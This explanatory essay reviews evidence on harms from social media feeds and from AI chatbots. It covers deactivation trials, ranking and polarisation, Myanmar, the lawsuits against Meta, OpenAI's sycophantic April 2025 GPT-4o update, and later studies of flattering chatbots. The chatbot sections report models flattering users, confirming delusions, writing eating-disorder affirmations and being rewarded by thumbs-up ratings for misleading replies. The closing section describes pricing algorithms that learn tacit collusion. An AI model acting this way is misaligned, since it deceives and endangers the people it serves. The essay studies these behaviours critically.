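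The positive estimates are about four times as large as the result Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook in an experiment with nearly five times as many participants as the 35 studies combined. Part of the difference may be real, since some of the trials restricted every platform and Allcott and colleagues restricted only one. But participants in the smaller trials knew whether they had quit and often expected quitting to help, and I think this very likely explains some of the gap.

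ScienceBlog reported that a 2026 review of 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media found several in which people felt worse after cutting back, and none that included anyone under 16. For younger teenagers, researchers have to rely on studies that follow people over time without restricting their social media use.

Those studies also conflict. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. The difference was 6.3 cases per 100 people, and the estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* discusses a large study in Manchester, which found that increases in a teenager's use did not predict more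 anxiety or depression the following year. A review of more than 150 longitudinal studies found modest harms from digital media, with the largest from social media, according to JAMA's *Major meta-analysis links social media to worse youth mental health* (2026).

Sceptics often cite a finding that technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. *Connected but at Risk*, a review, calls such associations "trivially small", but the share of variation explained is a poor guide to the size of an effect. If half of teenagers were heavy users and half were light users, 0.4% of the variation would correspond to a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations, twice the effect of leaving Facebook in the deactivation experiment. Neither effect would be large enough to explain most of the decline in young people's mental health, and a correlation doesn't establish that social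 media caused the gap.

Even expert bodies reviewing the same field draw on different evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) found that less than 1% of the sources in three prominent reports on teenagers and social media overlapped.

In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), psychologist Jonathan Haidt and researcher Zachary Rausch make the strongest case for large harms. They openly argue as prosecutors and combine experiments with surveys, company documents and testimony. Some of their evidence concerns harms that a study of average mood would miss. In an internal survey of Instagram users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. This is serious, but it is mainly a failure to protect children from strangers, and a chronological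 feed wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### What a small average can hide

A small average effect can still produce many new cases of illness in a large population. Suppose that symptoms follow a bell curve and that doctors diagnose depression in anyone more than z standard deviations above the average. If everyone's symptoms worsen by d standard deviations, the share of people above the threshold becomes

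1 − Φ(z − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If 5% of people are above the threshold at first, z is 1.645. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations, slightly less than the effect of leaving Facebook, raises their share to about 5.5%. That is roughly 540,000 more people per 100 million.

These 540,000 people were all just below the threshold already, and each got only slightly worse. The same average could also arise if one person in 20 worsened by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. That would produce about a million new cases per 100 million people, many of them severe. If an experiment reports only the average, readers can't tell which of these happened.

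WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) relays a similar argument from the Happier Lives Institute that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations could do substantial harm across millions or billions of young users. The multiplication is sound, but it also multiplies any error in the estimate. By the same calculation, a bias of 0.05 from participants' expectations would produce an estimate of 540,000 patients who don't exist.

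### The control group lives in the same society

Experiments on individuals can also miss harm that reaches people through others. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) distinguishes a local intervention, in which one person quits while her friends stay, from a global one, in which everyone quits. It compares the local intervention to persuading one smoker to quit in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers, where she would still breathe the others' smoke.

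If a teenager quits Instagram but her friends don't, she still hears about it at school. Her friends show her posts, spend less time with her in person, and may pass on their own anxieties. News outlets still write for social media. These effects reach both those who quit and those who stay, so they cancel out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

An experiment on individuals can underestimate how much social media affects a whole society. Suppose that using social media adds *a* to a person's distress, and that having everyone around her use it adds *b*. The experiment measures only *a*, because the people around both groups keep using social media. The effect of the whole society adopting it is *a* + *b*. If *a* is 0.05 standard deviations and *b* is 0.10, the experiment measures 0.05 when the society-wide effect is 0.15. In the earlier example, the share of people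 above the clinical threshold would then rise to about 6.7% instead of 5.5%.

These values are invented, and b could be negative. Felton notes, for example, that widespread use might push companies to remove harmful content. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. The estimate scales up trials in which people mostly cut down alone, so it could be too high or too low.

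Most trials also test the effect of quitting for a few weeks after years of use, while the debate is about teenagers who join and stay for years. A habit of comparing oneself with others may survive a three-week break. Felton suggests randomising entire schools, which would capture effects among classmates but still miss changes in the wider culture.

People could too easily use this argument to defend any claim of harm against any experiment that found little effect. Felton says only that small effects in individual trials are weak evidence against large effects on society, and he does not endorse the claim that social media caused the decline in mental health. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges did capture effects among classmates, and its estimate of 0.085 is not much larger than the 0.060 from deactivation. The two studies involved different products, people and measures, so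 this comparison is not conclusive, but it gives no sign of an enormous hidden effect.

### Users who wish the product didn't exist

There is better evidence that other people's use affects those who stay away. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave on their own. They then priced leaving if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to leave, and finally priced a deactivation of all participants, including themselves. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, so the answers could have real consequences.

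| Average among active users | Leave alone | Leave after others have been asked to | Everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Wants $55 | Wants $39 | Would pay $24 |
| Instagram | Wants $47 | Wants $37 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone on their campus to leave the platform. Students' main reason for using a product they wished didn't exist was fear of missing out. On average, they considered being the only one to leave TikTok $55 worse than continuing to use it, and everyone leaving $24 better. The $79 difference between these two outcomes implies a dollar value for this fear. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

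Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with maps to check whether students would say the same of any popular app. People still valued maps when everyone would lose them. The sample is a weakness, since only 57% of people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. People who would rather be rid of an app may be more willing to join.

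*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that students who use TikTok would pay an average of $24 for everyone to leave it, and that the average rises to $43 when non-users are included. This weakens a common defence of engagement as a proxy for users' welfare, which is that people wouldn't spend hours on something that made them worse off. In this case they would, because the alternative is to be left out. The cost to non-users is an externality, and a company can profit by increasing it, because anything that makes life without an account more awkward raises demand without improving the app. Ranking may strengthen the trap by making the app more absorbing, but a popular chronological feed could create one too.

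### What experiments found about politics

For the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One, led by Andrew Guess and published in 2023, included more than 20,000 users of each platform. For three months, some kept their normal feed and others had a chronological one. The chronological feed changed the political content people saw and made them spend less time on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources also did not reduce polarisation.

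Critics have questioned how well these results apply to ordinary times. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit misinformation, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was stricter than usual. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the research rigorous but described its independence as "by permission", because Meta controlled the data and knew what could be studied. The academics were unpaid and had final authority over the analysis and the text. According to Allcott and colleagues, who worked on the same project, Meta could not block publication.

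Comparing people who keep a ranked feed with people switched to a chronological one can also miss effects that reach both groups. Switching one person's feed doesn't change what parties and newspapers write to succeed in everyone else's. If ranking polarises a country by rewarding angrier politicians, people in both groups will live with those politicians.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another reason for the null results of the 2020 experiments. In their study of X, turning the algorithm on changed opinions, but turning it off did not. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The 2020 experiments only turned the algorithm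 off, so they would have missed a lasting effect of this kind.

Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. A shift that size would turn a 50–50 split on a question into about 55–45. The algorithm pushed people in the same direction, so the individual shifts added up. If it had moved half its users left and half right by the same amount, the overall split would barely have changed. But X's feed didn't change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. The estimate of its effect on opinions also comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed. Most users keep the default, so these people may not react as others would.

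A third experiment targeted particular posts instead of the whole ranking. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension they built, which relied on a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans used the extension for ten days. After three days of normal use, it moved such posts down the feed for some people and inserted more of them for others.

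People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the trend in American polarisation. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the extension removed about 91% of the hostile political posts that people would have seen and warmed them by about two degrees. The study didn't test whether the change lasted beyond the final survey, and people's anger and sadness while scrolling had already faded by then.

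The experiment does show that a company could reduce hostility without switching off its algorithm. It is less clear whether doing so would reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change, but people who saw fewer hostile posts had lower rates of likes (4.15% versus 4.96%) and reshares (0.46% versus 0.74%). In a study this small, those differences could be due to chance. A company that can run the same test on millions of people would soon know whether the differences were real, and if they were, it would have a reason not to make the change.

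### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a social media feed concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. In 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and said senior generals should be prosecuted for genocide.

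The mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, saying social media had played a "determining role". But the mission did not try to estimate how much of the violence Facebook had caused, and called for an independent investigation of that question. Later in 2018, Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

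Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. This is plausible because engagement ranking rewards posts that provoke a reaction, but the algorithms' effect is hard to separate from that of everything else happening at the time.

The persecution began long before the feed. In 2012, when only about 1% of the population was online, violence displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya. Facebook's later role also depended on deliberate misuse. The New York Times reported that as many as 700 people worked on a secret military operation that spread propaganda through popular Facebook pages it ran. Facebook had almost no moderation, and Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing its posts could speak Burmese. Some of the most alarming rumours in September 2017 spread as chain messages on Messenger,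 which has no ranked feed. Facebook's heavy weighting of comments, adopted in 2018, came too late to have contributed, although the company had been ranking posts by engagement for years.

Research outside Myanmar makes it more credible that social media contributed to the violence. Braghieri and colleagues cite studies finding that the spread of the social network VK in Russia and of Twitter increased hate crimes. But these studies measured the effect of a platform's arrival, not of how it ranked posts. Separating these effects in Myanmar would require Facebook's records of how many people saw hateful posts because the algorithm promoted them, and how many saw them because they followed the army's pages or received them from friends.

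On the present evidence, Facebook probably made it easier to prepare the public in Myanmar for atrocities, but nobody knows how much its ranking contributed. Even a small contribution to atrocities on this scale would be a terrible side effect. The case also shows how a global product can do the most damage in places its maker understands least, because engineers in California could run the same ranking in Burmese as in English without being able to read the Burmese posts it promoted.

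### The verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The companies said they would appeal. The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of children on its platforms.

In a much larger case that followed, Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, a week into a trial in Oakland (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Associated Press). Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* gives the sum as "up to $17.1 billion". Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. The settlement equals about a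 month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for children. It will set a hard cap on daily use, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays and limit features such as "like" counts. It also promised stronger age checks, better parental controls, and restrictions on bullying and on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. According to the Associated Press, the deal ties Meta's reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. This matters because children may move to a competitor's app if only one company limits its own. The deal also partly provides the collective exit that students in the TikTok study wanted, because logging off is easier when a cap applies to everyone.

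These changes limit how long children spend with the feed and what may appear in it, but Meta can still use predicted engagement as its proxy objective for ranking posts. The states claimed that Meta deliberately designed its products to addict children and hid the danger. If they are right, this approach may be appropriate, because the feed did what its designers intended and a better proxy wouldn't help.

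Some researchers object that the courts have drawn conclusions the science doesn't yet support. Average effects are small, reviews disagree, and nobody has run a randomised experiment on children under 16. A jury's decision about one woman can't show what happens to the typical user, and a company may settle a case to avoid risk without accepting that it caused harm. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a 2026 review, found that 107 of the 163 individual studies it examined were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people at a single point in time. Such studies can't show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

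This objection is right about what the verdicts prove, but the courts were answering different questions. A jury in a civil case decides what is more likely than not, and can find that a product badly harmed one person even if it barely affects the average user. The New Mexico case was largely about deception, and a company can mislead parents about a danger whether or not that danger explains a national trend in depression. Haidt and Rausch add that wrongly calling social media safe would be much worse than wrongly calling it dangerous, because the second mistake would mainly make children wait a few years for an account. They may underrate how much waiting would hurt isolated teenagers. In a 2024 Pew survey that they cite, 52% of teenagers said social media made them feel more accepted or gave them people who would support them through tough times.

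The remedy took years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. The states sued in 2023 and settled in 2026. Before the settlement, Meta added some protections, including separate accounts for teenagers, but child safety experts and former employees dismissed them as superficial. Girls who turned 13 in 2021 reached 18 in the year of the settlement, which made them too old for the protections it promised.

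## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week because it flattered users. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

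OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on what users liked in the moment, much as companies train feeds on engagement. But OpenAI reversed the update within days and published two accounts of the mistake, so we know more about how it happened than we do with feeds.

### How users' ratings entered the reward

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

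The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and gave the model fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. As an invented example, suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w, so training rewards flattery once w passes one third. Two changes that each raise w from 0 to 0.2 would pass if tested separately. Together they raise it to 0.4, and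 the flattering answer then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The man with the savings gives his thumbs-up that evening, long before he knows whether the restaurant makes money. Neither account gives the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings mattered compared with the other changes.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the update was misaligned in the strict sense, and more clearly so than Facebook's ranking.

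### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran safety tests on the new model and automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experts on its staff spent time talking to it. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms users without malicious intent. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

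In hindsight the testers were right, though OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A company that blocked a release every time testers had a vague doubt would release very little. The problem was that nobody could check whether the doubts were justified.

A/B tests are bad at detecting harm to a few users because they measure averages. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version of a chatbot and 100,000 keep the old one. Based on an estimate OpenAI published later, about 70 people in each group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose also that everyone rates the chatbot once, and that the update raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82% among everybody else. Even if all 70 vulnerable people who tried the update rated it negatively, the overall share would be 81.94%, and the company would conclude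 that users preferred the new version.

Vulnerable users might even like the update. Someone in a manic episode may be delighted when a chatbot agrees that he has a great mission, and give it a thumbs-up.

Counting crises instead of ratings would help, but not enough in a test this small. If 7 of the 70 people would have had a crisis that week anyway and the update doubled the number to 14, the increase could still be due to chance. A short test also misses harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

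OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before everyone else.

### One version for everyone

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first users had the update for about five days, including roughly three before the prompt change.

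ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Within two days, the update changed the advice that hundreds of millions of people received, whereas a person who flatters his friends can mislead only the people who know him. Every copy of the model had the same fault from the same training, so the failure was correlated.

The correlation also made the fault easier to find, because many people saw the same strange behaviour in the same weekend and complained at once. If only one conversation in 10,000 had become dangerously flattering, there would have been far fewer complaints, and each would have seemed to describe a single odd reply.

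Central control also let OpenAI respond quickly. The company could weaken the flattery in every conversation by editing one piece of text, and then replace the model for everyone. A developer that publishes a model for others to download can't do this, because the copies run on other people's computers. But a rollback can't undo what people did on bad advice, such as quitting a job or starting a quarrel, and OpenAI didn't estimate in either of its accounts how many people acted on such advice that week.

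### What 560,000 people showing signs means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot.

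*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. The estimates therefore correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of strong attachment. These groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. If the same share of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in April, that was about 350,000 people in the week of the update.

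These counts include everyone who showed signs, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. The numbers would be large even if ChatGPT had never hurt anyone, because people with mental illnesses use popular products too. ChatGPT may have helped some of them, for instance by persuading them to call a crisis line.

The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI compares its detection software to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is highly accurate. If the software flagged 7 users in every 10,000, and just 5 of those were mistakes, most of the people it flagged would be healthy. The software can also miss people who are ill but don't show it in what they type.

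To find out how many people ChatGPT harms, researchers would need to know how similar people fare without it. Rates of illness in the general population are a poor substitute, because distressed people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot and surveys measure symptoms differently from software that reads messages. It would be better to pay a random group of users to stop using ChatGPT for some weeks, as economists have done with Facebook.

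A company can more easily compare two versions of its chatbot, since it already assigns users to versions at random, but it would need a very large test. If a worse version raised the share of people with signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%, that would mean 56,000 more people a week among 800 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million users in each group. It has enough users, and it could justify giving millions of them a version it expected to be safer, but hardly one it expected to be worse.

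The October report also described improvements. Clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations and found that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common than with the August version of GPT-5.

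The report doesn't give the starting rate for the real-world reductions. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and the difference matters a great deal when more than a million people are in danger. The automated tests probably exaggerate the progress too. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model would do somewhat better on cases chosen because earlier models failed them.

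### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports the largest experiments on sycophancy in personal matters. The study first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

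That test's comparison with people is a little unfair, because choosing only posts with a guilty verdict sets the human endorsement rate to zero, even though some readers surely sympathised. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges. Their findings suggest that OpenAI's rollback removed only the most obvious flattery, since frequent endorsement was common across the industry.

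They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot was sycophantic, endorsing users about as often as leading commercial models do. These participants became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

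The other chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because flattery made people more stubborn and how much because criticism made them more sorry. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people tended to read those as approval. The experiments also didn't include a group that thought about the conflict without any AI, so they don't show that consulting a flattering chatbot is worse than consulting nobody.

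Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from 30 types, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. After participants said which way they were leaning, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some decided without help.

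The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who had no chatbot. They should have moved further apart if they had taken its arguments at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result had expected the opposite of what happened. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

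Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Users rated the extra-sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, which is evidence against the idea that companies must keep making chatbots more flattering to attract customers. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a flattering chatbot to a disapproving one. These findings can both be true if people like moderate agreement more than either heavy flattery or disapproval.

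The two sets of experiments may also have produced different results because the chatbot has more of the relevant information in one than in the other. It has all the relevant facts when someone asks how to divide money between shares and savings, and can bring up points the person has missed, but it has only one side of the story when someone describes a fight with his sister.

Both teams measured averages among ordinary adults after short conversations, so they could have missed serious harm to a few people.

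### Flattery in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for these rarer cases in the company's records. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with its chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation had "disempowerment potential", meaning that it could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment to the chatbot, or act against their own values.

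The most common severe form was distortion of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

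Typically, a user brought a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user returned with a bigger one. Claude rarely invented the false beliefs itself. Some of these conversations continued for dozens of exchanges, until the user saw ordinary technical glitches as evidence of a conspiracy. A few users said they had then ended relationships or sent angry messages. In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, people had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted.

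The study also looked at user ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI had added in April. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people had come to believe something false. Ratings were below average only where people had already noticed the harm, as when they regretted sending a message. A developer that rewards thumbs-up would therefore risk training its model to mislead people in ways they don't notice.

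That risk depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were, which made it safer than using raw ratings.

The rates are uncertain. The classifier agreed with human judges to within one level of severity more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people seldom return to tell a chatbot that it misled them. But when a problem is this rare, false positives can easily make an estimate too high. The records also can't show what would have happened without Claude. Someone who believes he is being followed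 might have found agreement in an online forum instead.

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any single cause. Anthropic had released new models shortly before June, but the increase was gradual, and people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

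### The lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

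OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. This response addresses the complaint about children more directly than the one about adults with delusions.

These allegations go well beyond one update that lasted less than a week, and no court has yet settled them. If they reach trial, the evidence may be more direct than in the cases about social media feeds, because a chatbot's replies to one person are recorded word for word, while a feed's influence on a teenager is spread over thousands of posts by other people. A jury could read what ChatGPT wrote to someone the night before a suicide. It would still have to decide whether that person would have lived if the replies had been different, and the transcript may not be enough to settle that.

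As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public, so they may not need the population-wide comparison missing from its figures.

### Whether newer models flatter less

Newer models are less sycophantic on simple tests, such as the early ones that checked whether a model would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated tests of this kind on four recent models, nearly every score was at or close to zero, so such tests can no longer distinguish one new model from another. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which covers four years of releases, likewise links a model's ability to hold its position under pressure to its generation.

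*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how often 106 models agreed with a statement when the user added a tag such as "right?", compared with when the user didn't. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with the tag, GPT-4o 8 points less often, and the much newer GPT-6.1-Sol 28 points less often. Most model families showed the same shift towards less agreement in newer models, though not at every step.

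A model that ignored the user's hint would score zero. A model that scores −28 is still reacting to the hint, but in the opposite direction, so a lower score isn't always better. GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update became notorious for flattery, already resisted the hint, so the test evidently measures something narrower than what went wrong with that update.

Broader measures show less progress. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

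A Stanford study found that language models have become more prone to agreeing with the user, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more"), a November 2026 report in the Russian magazine TechInsider. Owen Queen and a colleague tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 well-known quirks described in earlier papers. Almost half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but three, including this one, had grown stronger.

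These results conflict less than they seem to, because sycophancy covers several kinds of behaviour. A model can refuse to say that two and two make five and still tell a user that he was right to stop speaking to his brother. Companies can train a model not to agree with false claims by checking its answers against known facts, but no comparable set of correct answers exists for family quarrels.

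Models also still struggle in long conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue with eight widely used models over five exchanges in each of 500 scenarios, repeating requests and pushing back as a real person might. They scored separately whether a model held to the facts and whether it responded properly to the user's feelings. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure. When told to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive.

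The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But they show why OpenAI can't simply eliminate flattery, since someone in distress may stop listening to a chatbot that lectures them. Pulipaka and colleagues add that no training method reliably fixes sycophancy yet, because models can learn it even from carefully filtered data.

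## Pricing algorithms and groups of AI agents that do harm by interacting

Some harms appear only when several AI systems respond to one another, so developers may miss them if they test each system alone. By contrast, a chatbot that flatters users does harm in individual conversations, and its developer can find the fault by testing that one model. Pricing software is the best-studied example of harm from such interactions, because economists can calculate what prices would have been if the sellers had competed.

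### How algorithms learn not to undercut each other

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns €1,000 a day if both charge a high price, and €600 if both charge a low price. A station that undercuts its rival earns €1,400, but only until the rival responds. An owner who cared only about today's profit would always undercut, but one who expects a cut to start a price war may leave the price alone. If both owners think this way, drivers pay the high price even though the owners never agreed to anything. Economists call this tacit collusion.

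Whether it lasts depends on how patient the sellers are. Let C be a station's daily profit when both prices are high, D its profit on the day it undercuts, and P its daily profit in a price war that never ends. If the owner values tomorrow's profit at δ times today's, keeping the price high pays when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

With the profits above, the threshold is 400/800, or 0.5. Most businesses are far more patient than that from one day to the next.

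Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple software would discover this strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. In their basic simulation, two sellers each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each had charged. The table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 situations. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually came to choose the price with the highest estimate. After each period, a program updated the entry it had just used:

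new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation),

where α sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

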